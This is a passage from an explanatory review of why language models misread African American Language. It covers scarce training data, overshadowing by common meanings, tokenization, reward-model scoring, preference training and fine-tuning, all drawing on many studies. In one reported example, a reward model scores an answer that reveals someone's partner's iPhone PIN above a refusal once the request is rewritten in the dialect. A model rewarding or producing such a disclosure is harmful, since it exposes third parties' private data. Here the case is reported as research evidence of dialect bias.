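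These two studies suggest that a model will learn AAL's grammatical patterns before their meanings. "He running" is easy to handle because it means the same as "he is running" in mainstream English. Stressed BEEN is harder because a model that relies on mainstream English will read it as the ordinary "been" and get the meaning wrong.

### Common and rare facts

It is well established that language models are more accurate on facts that appear more often in their training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents, and the study reports both correlational and causal evidence for the link. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the study estimated that models would have to grow by many orders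 of magnitude to do well on the rarest.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50, and scored how much of each reference was real. For 16 models with a standard design and known size, the scores fitted an S-shaped curve:

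quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the function used in the first section to turn a difference in reward scores into a probability. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Model size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, a tenfold increase in the number of works raised quality by about 0.08, while a tenfold increase in model size within Meta's Llama family raised it by about 0.22.

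The number of publications is only a stand-in for how often a topic appears in training text. It also affects how hard the task is, because a model is more likely to name a real reference by chance when a topic has a million papers. The study is therefore better evidence for the general pattern than for the exact slope.

Newer work suggests that the largest models have learned many rare facts but cannot always retrieve them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared, then either let it continue the text or added a question at the end. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions.

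Frontier models had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. But among the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting the model reason in writing before it answered narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

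These results qualify the older forecast that only enormous growth would help with rare knowledge, and they suggest how a model could define stressed BEEN correctly and still misread it. A question about AAL grammar resembles the articles that explain the rule, but a message written in AAL resembles conversations that the corpus mostly lacks. However, Calderon and colleagues did not test dialect. Wikipedia is one of the sources developers take most care to include, while AAL conversation could easily be missing from a model altogether.

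### When a common meaning displaces a rare one

A model that lacks a fact could in principle say so, but in the failures that matter most here, it gives a fluent answer based on the wrong reading. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines a process that could cause this. Suppose a corpus often continues "Happy New" with "Year" and occasionally continues "Happy Groundhog" with "Day". A model may learn to write "Year" after both, because it has linked "Year" to the shared word "Happy" and ignored the word that differs.

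To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial strings with this structure, making one pattern from 2 to 100 times as common as the other. The error rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of that ratio, so each doubling added about the same amount of error. Errors also increased when the shared part was long and the distinguishing part short. Every string in the training data was correct, so the models had not copied a mistake.

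On both counts, "she been married" looks like a hard case, because only a missing "'s" separates it from the much more common "she's been married". The experiments did not include this sentence or any other AAL, so the explanation is inferred from artificial data. But it does explain why the model settles on one particular wrong meaning, which scarcity alone does not.

Larger models made more of these errors in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, while Gu and colleagues found that larger models learn rarer facts. These findings are compatible because the biographies Gu and colleagues used did not compete with a more common pattern. A larger model may have the capacity to store an unfamiliar person's birthplace and still apply a common pattern too widely where two meanings share the same words. GPT-4.1's success with "let alone" fits this account, since the phrase has no common competing meaning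 in the sentences tested.

### Tokenization

Developers build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from a sample of text. It tends to split spellings that were rare in that sample into more tokens. "Building" is typically one token, while "buildin'" may become three.

*We're Calling an Intervention* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2024) gives the example of "coffee" and its misspelling "cofee". The older model BERT handles "coffee" as one token but receives "cofee" as "co", "fe" and "e". It has learned a great deal about the token for "coffee", but must work out the same meaning from three fragments that each appear in many unrelated words.

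Researchers altered Wikipedia text in nine ways and gave BERT extra training on up to about 26,000 altered sentences. Some changes affected spelling, such as swapping similar consonants to turn "boots" into "poodz", while others affected meaning, such as replacing words with their opposites. A few examples of altered spelling helped, but adding more made little difference. With altered meanings, BERT needed far more data but eventually improved greatly. BERT is small and old by current standards, but the contrast suggests that adding text in African American Language (AAL) may help models more with unfamiliar meanings than with unfamiliar spellings.

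In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang examined the tokenizers of current models and then looked for dialect gaps at every later stage. The study uses three collections of matched texts. The first pairs AAL tweets with versions that people rewrote in mainstream English. The second was made by applying grammatical rules to mainstream sentences to generate five dialects. The third is ReDial, a set of reasoning problems in AAL and mainstream English, which Yang corrected and reformatted into 1,200 pairs.

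On the tweets, seven tokenizers used an average of 0.07 more tokens per word for AAL, or about one extra token every 14 words. That makes AAL slightly slower and more expensive to process. In the rule-generated text, Appalachian, African American and Chicano English needed more tokens than mainstream English, while Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. Yang points out that this ordering loosely follows the groups' average incomes in the United States, though with six varieties that could easily be a coincidence.

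Yang's own measurements show that token counts are a poor guide to how well a model predicts a dialect. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. It was 3.1 times as high for the rule-generated AAL as for the mainstream originals, 4.0 times for Indian English and 4.9 times for Singaporean English, so the two varieties with the fewest tokens were the hardest to predict. This mismatch between token counts and perplexity remains even though the ratios are probably too high, since rule-generated text may contain more dialect features than real speakers use.

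To test the tokenizer's role more directly, Yang had nine fine-tuned models read the ReDial problems one character at a time. If the way the tokenizer splits AAL words caused the errors, the accuracy gap should have shrunk. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. With either way of reading, the models were also more uncertain about the next token in the AAL text in 93% of pairs. According to the paper's introduction, this uncertainty gap was narrower with single characters, but the detailed results show no consistent narrowing.

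The experiment rules out one explanation, that models understand AAL well and fail only because of how its words are split when the model reads them. The tokenizer could still be partly responsible. The models were trained with their usual tokenizers, and seeing AAL words broken up throughout training could have weakened what they learned. Testing that would require training two models from scratch with different tokenizers.

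### Loss on matched texts

The gap of 0.56 nats is an average over nine base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 and did not shrink in the larger models. Since e^0.56 is about 1.75, perplexity was about 1.75 times higher on the AAL versions. If a model gave the right token a typical probability of 1 in 10 in a mainstream problem, that probability would fall to about 1 in 17.5 in the AAL version.

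Even a model that knew AAL perfectly would show part of this gap. Because AAL is rare in the corpus, an ideal predictor would give it a low probability at the start of each text, so the first AAL forms would add to its loss. This extra loss occurs only once per text. If one document in 15,000 is AAL, recognising the dialect adds at most ln 15,000, or about 9.6 nats, which is less than 0.1 nats per token over a 100-token problem. Reasoning problems in AAL must be rarer than AAL in general, but even at one document in a million the increase would be only 0.14 nats per token. Most of the gap must come from AAL that the models have not learned or from choices within the dialect that nobody could predict, such as which of several spellings a writer will use.

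### Gradients

Yang also examined how training on each text would change a model. A gradient lists the small adjustment to each of the model's parameters that would lower its loss on a text. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If a model learned from meaning alone, the AAL and mainstream versions of a problem should produce nearly identical gradients.

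Their average similarity was 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two different mainstream problems. Yang concludes that models find AAL versions of familiar content harder to learn from than unrelated mainstream documents.

That conclusion goes too far, because the "unrelated" documents were other ReDial problems, which shared a format, a formal style and often a type of task. The comparison shows that a text's wording affects its gradient more than its subject does. It would help to compare two different AAL problems. If their similarity were also about 0.57, the gradients would reflect only style and would not suggest that AAL is harder to learn from.

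In another useful check, Yang damaged the mainstream problems in various ways and compared them with the originals. The perplexity figures below are medians from a larger set of models.

| Version compared with the mainstream original | Gradient similarity | Perplexity relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Different mainstream problem | 0.57 | not applicable |
| 5% of characters replaced at random | 0.50 | 1.36 |
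| Random characters inserted at a 5% rate | 0.47 | 1.58 |
| 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 | 2.06 |
| AAL | 0.35 | 1.65 |
| Random capitals | 0.34 | 1.41 |
| Alternating capitals | 0.29 | 0.92 |

Deleting 15% of the characters changed the gradients about as much as AAL did, and alternating capitals changed them more. The result may therefore reflect unusual spelling and form in general and have little to do with AAL in particular.

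In the last row, alternating capitals gave the least similar gradients but slightly lower perplexity than the original text, so dissimilar gradients don't necessarily mean high perplexity. The perplexity is probably low because alternating capitals split words into more tokens, and once the first tokens identify a word, the rest are easy to predict. Per-token figures can therefore understate the difficulty of text that splits into many tokens, including some AAL.

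Across all the models, gradient similarity also had almost no correlation with whether a model answered both versions correctly (r = −0.013). Yang takes this as evidence that the gradient differences don't simply reflect difficult problems. It also means the differences don't explain why models get more AAL problems wrong.

### Reward models

Preference training could correct some of these gaps, but only if reward models treat the two dialects alike. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer to each ReDial problem, with the question written once in mainstream English and once in AAL. A reward model that responded only to meaning would give the answer the same score both times.

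Five of the ten models gave higher scores when the question was in mainstream English and three when it was in AAL, all by statistically significant margins. Across all ten, scores were slightly higher for mainstream English on programming problems and for AAL on logic and planning. In one pair of models from the research institute Ai2, the version built on a base model favoured mainstream English and the version built on a fine-tuned model favoured AAL.

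In a separate test without the problems, Yang asked for the greatest thing ever in one word or part of a word. The possible answers were tokens found only in the AAL texts, such as "lil", or only in the mainstream ones, such as "regardless". The reward models generally scored the AAL tokens higher. This is evidence that the models don't simply penalize AAL vocabulary, but "lil" and "regardless" differ in tone and meaning as well as dialect, and neither is a sensible answer.

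A more basic limitation of the test with full problems is that Yang varied the question and kept the answer fixed, while preference training compares different answers to the same question. A reward model that scores every answer to an AAL question half a point lower would still rank those answers the same way. The test therefore can't show whether a reward model would favour a worse answer because of dialect, but it does show that the model's scores depend on features unrelated to answer quality.

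### Accuracy on reasoning problems

The clearest evidence of harm is lower accuracy on the AAL problems in ReDial, which covers programming, logic, mathematics and planning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, solved 91.1% of the mainstream problems and 88.0% of the AAL ones, so its error rate was about a third higher on AAL (12.0% compared with 8.9%). All eight models that Yang tested did worse on AAL overall, by 1.5 to 5.7 points, both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

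GPT-5.5 was far more accurate on both dialects when it reasoned in writing, but its overall gap only fell from 3.7 points to 3.1. Calderon and colleagues' results would suggest a larger reduction if the only difficulty were recalling stored knowledge, although recalling facts and reading a problem are different tasks.

Unlike the gradients, accuracy also distinguished AAL from noise. It fell by 3.1 points on AAL, but only by 0.04 to 1.2 points on the damaged and machine-translated versions. Models therefore handle text with random characters missing better than a variety of English that millions of people use. The overshadowing experiments suggest this may be because an AAL sentence can already make sense in mainstream English with a different meaning, whereas a misspelled word usually has only one plausible correction. Yang did not sort the errors by type, so it is unclear how many came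 from misread grammar.

Some AAL versions may also differ slightly in meaning or be more ambiguous. Yang checked the other two collections with a model that converts a text's meaning into numbers, and found that the paired texts were very similar in meaning. The check did not cover ReDial. It would also be a weak test for this kind of error, because a model that mistakes "She BEEN married" for "She's been married" would rate the two as close in meaning. Having AAL speakers read both versions of each problem would give better evidence.

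Yang argues that the disadvantage arises and accumulates at every stage, from the tokenizer to the finished assistant. The measurements show only that a gap is visible at every stage. The study trained no models, and even its gradients came from base models that had finished pretraining. A gap that formed entirely during pretraining could produce the same pattern, because each later stage starts from the pretrained model.

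## Why fine-tuning seldom supplies what pretraining left out

Fine-tuning could in principle repair a gap in the corpus, because developers choose the data for it. A few thousand good examples of stressed BEEN might teach a model what trillions of tokens of web text did not. Yet Yang found that finished assistants still did worse on AAL problems than on mainstream ones. This is partly because preference training mostly reweights answers the model could already give, and partly because fine-tuning data rarely contain the cases the model gets wrong.

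### How preference training changes probabilities

If developers trained a model only to please the reward model, it could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so they usually also penalise it for moving away from the model they started with. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × drift

Drift is the average of ln(new probability / base probability) over the new model's answers. Developers choose β, and a larger β weakens the penalty.

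At the best possible trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. That is true only if reward − (1/β) × ln(new probability / base probability) comes to the same number for every answer to a prompt. Rearranging gives a standard result, which appears in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), a study of the value differences that reward models take over from base models:

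new probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers:

new odds = base odds × exp(β × difference in reward)

Suppose a user writes "she been married", and the base model answers from the right reading with probability 0.001 and from the wrong reading with probability 0.2 (these numbers are invented). The wrong reading is then 200 times as likely. Fine-tuning makes the two equally likely only if β times the difference in their rewards equals ln 200, or about 5.3. If β is 1, and answers from the right reading get a reward of 5.3 while all others get zero, each of the two readings ends up with a probability of about 17%.

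How hard that is depends on β. Under the formula that links reward scores to human choices, a lead of 5.3 points means that people prefer the right reading 99.5% of the time. If β is 10, a lead of 0.53 is enough, and people need to prefer the right reading only 63% of the time. Fairly consistent raters can therefore overcome a low starting probability if the developers let the model move far enough from where it started.

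But if no fine-tuning prompt distinguishes the two readings, the difference in reward is zero and the odds stay at 200 to 1, whatever β is. Users can still get the wrong reading more often. Suppose the reward model gives both readings two extra points because both answers are direct and polite. With β at 1, both become about three times as likely, and the right reading rises from 0.1% to 0.3% while the wrong one rises from 20% to 65%.

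The formula assumes that the new model can take on any set of probabilities, separately for each prompt, and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. It also takes the reward as given, even if the reward is mistaken. As Christian and colleagues note, real training only approximates this result. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt also changes its answers to others. A model that learned to ask about ambiguous phrases in mainstream English might start asking about "she been married" too. The "base probability" is also that of the model preference training starts from, which has usually already learned to imitate example answers.

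The formula covers every possible answer, but in practice developers sample and compare only a few answers to each prompt, which also makes rare readings harder to learn. If they draw four independent samples per set, an answer with probability 0.001 appears in about four of every 1,000 sets. Only about two sets in 1,000 contain both the right and wrong readings, which a rater needs in order to choose between them.

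### What the fine-tuning data cover

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested what happens when the answers some people want are missing from the choices. They compared values on two scales from international surveys. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to an emphasis on self-expression. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers to everyday chatbot requests. Preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 language models almost always gave secular, self-expressive answers in English. On average across the models, four sampled answers included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time.

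The researchers then fine-tuned two Llama models using an artificial rater, a language model that always chose the answer closer to one particular value. Such consistent choices should be easy to learn from. But with ordinary sampled answers, the fine-tuned models expressed that value better than the originals only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. The researchers next instructed a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. With these answers, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the originals about 70% to 90% of the time.

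The prompts, rater and fine-tuning methods were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the available answers limited what the models could learn. It is less clear what would happen with a dialect. Zhang and colleagues point out that the models could already express traditional values but didn't do so by default. A model that has never learned stressed BEEN might give four misreadings when asked for four different answers. Diverse sampling would help most where a model has stored something but seldom retrieves it, as Calderon and colleagues found with rare facts.

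The prompts in fine-tuning data matter as much as the answers, but there seems to be no published count of how much dialect they contain. HH, an early preference dataset from Anthropic, has 169,352 comparisons. If AAL were as rare in it as Deas and colleagues found it to be in RedPajama, about 11 comparisons would involve AAL, and probably none would depend on understanding stressed BEEN. The true share could be higher, because people write to chatbots more casually than they write web pages, or lower, if people change how they write when doing paid work.

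The people who compare the answers are a small group too. According to Zhang and colleagues, 115 people produced the comparisons in HH, all in English. PRISM, a later dataset built for diversity, drew on 1,500 people, but only 1% of its comparisons were in languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues' own dataset has 3,603 raters and is 66% non-English. But these figures count English as one language, so a dataset can look broad and still contain no AAL.

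Raters who don't know a dialect can also fail to recognize the error when they see it. In Kuha's class, at most 26 of 40 students (65%) read "She BIN married" correctly, even though they had just learned the rule. Raters who did equally well would barely reach the 63% agreement needed with the weak penalty in the example above, and would fall far short of the 99.5% needed with the strong one.

Developers could still discover the problem through testing, if their tests covered it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) uses an unusually broad set of tests, drawn from 12 public benchmarks with close to 100 subdivisions. Its "Culture" category contains two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendation. A model could do very well on both without knowing anything about the customs of most of the world.

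A misreading can survive fine-tuning if no prompt triggers it, no rater recognises it and no test measures it. This is plausible, but nobody has traced the whole sequence for a particular dialect error. The experiment on values establishes only the part about missing answers.

### Biases that follow the base model

If fine-tuning mostly adjusts what is already there, models built on the same base should remain similar when fine-tuned on different data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by fine-tuning two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, to see how much the results varied by chance.

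The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of reasoning that psychologists first described in people. They did not measure dialect bias or how well a model understood any group's language. One test covered anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate. The model chose how much to allocate for some purpose, both with no hint and after being asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The researchers used the difference between its answers to calculate a score between −1 and 1.

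Itzhak and colleagues then treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and checked which models lay close together. They used the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are tight and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping the models by base model gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Fully fine-tuned versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, also grouped by base model.

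Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. The comparison favours the base model over the instruction data, but 0.104 is still a low score. On average, models with different bases were only about 12% farther apart than models with the same base. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the experiment does not show that their training text alone caused the difference. To keep costs down, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Fuller fine-tuning might have had a larger effect.

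Fine-tuning also had a large effect on some individual biases. One test measured whether a conclusion's believability affects how a model judges a valid argument. Before fine-tuning, T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero. Afterwards, the original fine-tuned version of T5 scored 0.50 and that of OLMo scored −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, the bias in most models kept the direction associated with their base model. The base model therefore seems to have influenced the direction of the bias, which became visible only after fine-tuning.

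*Cross-Care* by Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) is an older study of models now several generations out of date, but it is closer to the subject of omission because it concerns what models associate with different groups of people. Chen and colleagues gave each model sentences stating that patients with a certain disease in America usually belong to a certain group, then ranked the groups by the probability the model assigned to each sentence. They did this for 89 diseases, and for 15 of them they compared the models' rankings with those from official US survey figures.

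Agreement here is a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and 0 for no relation. Across the publicly available models tested, fine-tuned or not, the median agreement with the real figures was −0.05 and the highest was 0.33. Fine-tuning didn't improve agreement. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 family, training on example answers, or on preferences without a separate reward model, left the ranking of racial and ethnic groups almost unchanged. The official chat version, trained with human feedback, and a version with further pretraining on medical text changed the ranking more, but neither moved it closer to the real figures.

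Chen and colleagues also tested the models in Chinese, French and Spanish. They found that fine-tuning mostly changed a model's associations in the language of the preference data and left its associations in the other languages unchanged. This fits the coverage argument, since the models changed mostly in the language that the fine-tuning data covered.

*Cross-Care* is much weaker evidence about where the errors came from. Chen and colleagues counted how often groups and diseases appeared near each other in the Pile, an open corpus, and compared the counts with the rankings of models trained only on that corpus. The racial or ethnic group mentioned most often with a disease was usually not the one the model ranked first. The counts also didn't separate "white" as a description of a person from "white" in "white blood cells". The study shows that fine-tuning left false associations in place,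 but not that missing text caused them.

### A subject removed before pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came closest to a causal test in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering one sensitive area of biology out of the text for some of the models. They then trained the filtered models on text about the missing subject. The gap persisted through up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training.

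Three hundred million tokens is a lot of text compared with what fine-tuning is likely to include for a dialect. If AAL made up 0.01% of a 550-billion-token corpus, the corpus would contain 55 million tokens of it. But 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the models' pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues call it a fairly small amount in absolute terms. Longer training might have closed the gap.

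Whether the result carries over to dialect or culture depends on what is missing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering has lasting effects on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies such as toxicity. They propose this to explain why filtering out toxic text did not reliably make other researchers' models safer.

Much cultural knowledge is precise in this sense. If few documents record what guests should bring to a particular kind of funeral, that knowledge may be hard to add through later training. Grammar should be easier to restore, since a model can generalize from related constructions, as Misra and Mahowald's small models did. Stressed BEEN probably falls in between, since it is a familiar form with an unfamiliar meaning.

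AAL is also scarce in most corpora rather than absent, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove their subject completely. Even a few real examples in the pretraining data could help later fine-tuning work. A direct test would be to pretrain two small models, one with ordinary AAL conversation and one without, then fine-tune both on the same AAL examples and count how many the second needs to match the first. Such a test should be feasible at the scale Misra and Mahowald used, but nobody appears to have published one.

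### What fine-tuning can teach, and what it costs

Fine-tuning can teach a model new information. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in one of Google's PaLM 2 models, using short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out which facts the model had already learned, they asked it each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt and the amount of randomness. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer.

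They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size but different composition, and tested it on separate questions. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned them all but had become worse at questions outside the training set. The table gives accuracy on all the test questions, both when the model performed best on another set of questions and after 50 passes.

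| What the base model knew about the fine-tuning facts | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Its most likely answer was always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Its most likely answer was sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Only its less likely answers were ever right | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| No answer was ever right | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model mostly lost accuracy on facts it had already known. After 50 passes through only unknown facts, its accuracy on the facts it had once known best was 55.8%, down from 95.6% at the best stopping point. The harm also spread across subjects, so training on where places are could increase errors about who founded what. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to give answers that its existing knowledge didn't support.

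Accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% when half the facts in the fine-tuning data were known to the model and half were unknown. Stopping training early avoided this drop, but only because the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to add them. When the researchers replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8% however long they trained, but the model declined more than 40% of the questions. Someone asking about an undocumented custom would at least be better off with "I don't know" than with a confident mistake.

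Training on facts the model recalled only some of the time gave the best results. This suggests that fine-tuning is good at making unreliable knowledge reliable, so it may help with dialects a model has partly learned. But the experiment used one model and tested isolated facts, and the fine-tuned versions got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right. Grammatical rules carry over to new sentences, so fine-tuning on a dialect could do considerably more good relative to harm.

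Teaching a dialect could still have side effects. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that after a model learns new facts, it becomes more likely to produce the words from the answers it learned, even in unrelated contexts. By analogy, a model trained on stressed BEEN might start to read the ordinary "she's been married" to mean that she still is. Anyone who adds dialect examples would also need to test the model on mainstream sentences.

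*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) examines three areas that pretraining covered poorly: new facts, scientific reasoning and, closer to dialect, languages with little text. Models trained with standard fine-tuning or LoRA learned the new material but forgot a substantial amount of the old. Those trained with methods that gave less weight to difficult examples had the opposite problem and learned less of the new task. The risk to old abilities is greatest when the loss is high, usually early in training, so the paper proposes adjusting the size of each training step to the loss. AAL text has a higher loss than mainstream text, so this may matter when fine-tuning on it.

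Developers can also mix some of the original pretraining text into the new data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this greatly reduces forgetting, both in base models and in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. A community group adapting a model to its own dialect would rarely have that text, because most developers keep it private. The paper points to a substitute: text generated by the model to resemble its pretraining data. Such text would protect the model's common abilities, but it would probably contain very little of any dialect that the model seldom writes.

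Forgetting seems milder in ordinary practice than these experiments might suggest. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models before and after various kinds of further training. They counted the questions that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, because gains can hide losses in an average, and they corrected for lucky guesses. Turning base models into assistants caused low to moderate forgetting and substantial gains, especially in mathematics. The researchers think these gains came mostly from better use of existing knowledge. This would explain why standard fine-tuning, which adds little new material, does little harm but fills few gaps. Larger amounts of later training, such as continued pretraining on dialect, might do more.

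Some apparent gaps may not come from pretraining. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on an artificial language with known grammatical rules, then fine-tuned on text that used only some of them. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact for much longer. The paper reports a similar pattern with natural language. An assistant fine-tuned almost entirely on mainstream English could likewise stop using AAL grammar that its base model had learned. Running the same AAL sentences through the base model and the assistant would help distinguish this loss from a gap in the pretraining corpus. If the grammar was lost in fine-tuning, further fine-tuning on a modest amount of AAL might restore it.

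## How preference training can widen the gaps

A gap between two groups can widen even when a model improves for both. If fine-tuning raises accuracy by 30 points for speakers of mainstream English but by only 15 points for speakers of another variety, the second group falls further behind. Preference training may also make a model worse for a group.

Each step of preference training can disadvantage African American Language (AAL). Raters who don't know stressed BEEN may prefer an answer that misreads it, and the reward model learns from their choices. The reward model may also score AAL badly where no rater made a mistake, because of gaps in the language model it was built from. Developers then train the assistant on those scores, which can strengthen the misreading or push the assistant's own writing further towards mainstream English.

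### Who compares the answers

Developers publish little about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, describes the raters for a 2022 Anthropic paper. All of them lived in the United States, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's education. Their racial mix was close to the country's, but they were much better educated, and the figures don't show how many spoke or understood AAL. For its Claude 3 and Claude 4 models, Anthropic has disclosed only that data work platforms recruit and manage the workers.

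OpenAI described its raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but most human preference datasets since then have lacked such details, according to *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024). Of the four main chat models in that study, only Meta's Llama 2 Chat learned from human comparisons. The other three learned from comparisons made by another language model, GPT-4, so they could pick up its misreadings too.

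Recruiting AAL speakers as raters would not necessarily bring in their preferences. Zhang and colleagues told raters to follow their own opinions, but note that raters often have to apply an external rubric instead.

The choice of raters can change many of the verdicts in preference data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues studied two preference datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) and found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They selected raters by consistency rather than background, so the result doesn't show how including AAL speakers would change the verdicts.

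Raters can also bring prejudice. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who don't speak AAL often perceive it as obscene or offensive, and earlier research found that AAL tweets were more likely to be labeled "offensive". A rater who marks down an answer because the dialect seems offensive adds a bias that doesn't come from missing text. This bias would be hard to find in public data. *BA-DPO* (2026), which tests whether preference training absorbs biases that raters share, reports no known public dataset that both identifies its raters and contains answers marked for race or gender.

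### How reward models score AAL

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a public benchmark. Each example has a request, a better answer and a worse one, and a reward model passes if it gives the better answer the higher score. A model that guessed would pass half the time. The researchers then rewrote every request and answer in AAL, using ten rules that changed the grammar and ten that changed spellings to reflect pronunciation.

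All 17 reward models were 1 to 7 percentage points less accurate on the AAL versions. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

In one example, the request in mainstream English was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", and a reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that supplied the PIN "1234". When the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model scored the answer with the PIN above the refusal.

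Two other examples suggest that some errors came from the dialect of the answers rather than from misreading the user. One user asked for help with blood test results and another asked where to euthanise a sick dog. The rules changed nothing in either request, so only the answers differed between versions. For the dog's owner, one reward model chose sympathetic advice when the answers were in mainstream English, but a bare refusal when they were in AAL. Assistants seldom answer in AAL, so this kind of error probably matters less in practice than a misread request. Rewriting only the requests would better test whether reward models understand AAL speakers.

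The rewritten text may also have been less natural than real AAL. In an earlier check of the spelling rules, AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Awkward text could therefore explain some of the lost accuracy.

Another of Mire and colleagues' experiments makes this more likely. They compared the scores that reward models gave to the same text in AAL and mainstream English. When the AAL text was generated by rules, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03, which are moderate to large by the usual standards. On 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets with mainstream versions, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no clear difference.

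The human-written pairs have a different weakness, because the reward models had to score each tweet as a response even though there was no request. But if reward models simply penalised AAL, the penalty should have appeared in the tweets as well. The inconsistent preferences that Yang found in ten other reward models are also evidence against a uniform penalty.

The last experiment compared mainstream and AAL answers to the same AAL request. All 17 models scored the mainstream answer higher, though in 13 of them the advantage was slightly smaller than when the request was in mainstream English. Training on such scores would push an assistant to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English.

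Some AAL speakers may prefer replies in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English. An assistant can fully understand AAL and still reply in mainstream English.

Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models are less accurate on AAL because preference data contain too little of it. They ran a dialect classifier on up to 30,000 examples from each public dataset used to train the reward models and found consistently low AAL scores. They didn't test this by adding AAL and retraining the models, so they present it as a plausible partial explanation.

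Predictability may matter too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that models used as judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and that human preference data favour familiar text. The study itself finds that fine-tuning barely changes a model's preference for predictable text. AAL is harder for base models to predict, so a reward model with this preference could score it lower even if no rater ever had. One test would be to check whether the least predictable AAL answers lose the most points.

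A reward model's preference for familiar phrasing would be difficult to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models respond to the writing styles of particular model families. It warns that simple corrections won't work, because style is hard to separate from content.

### Values carried over from the base model

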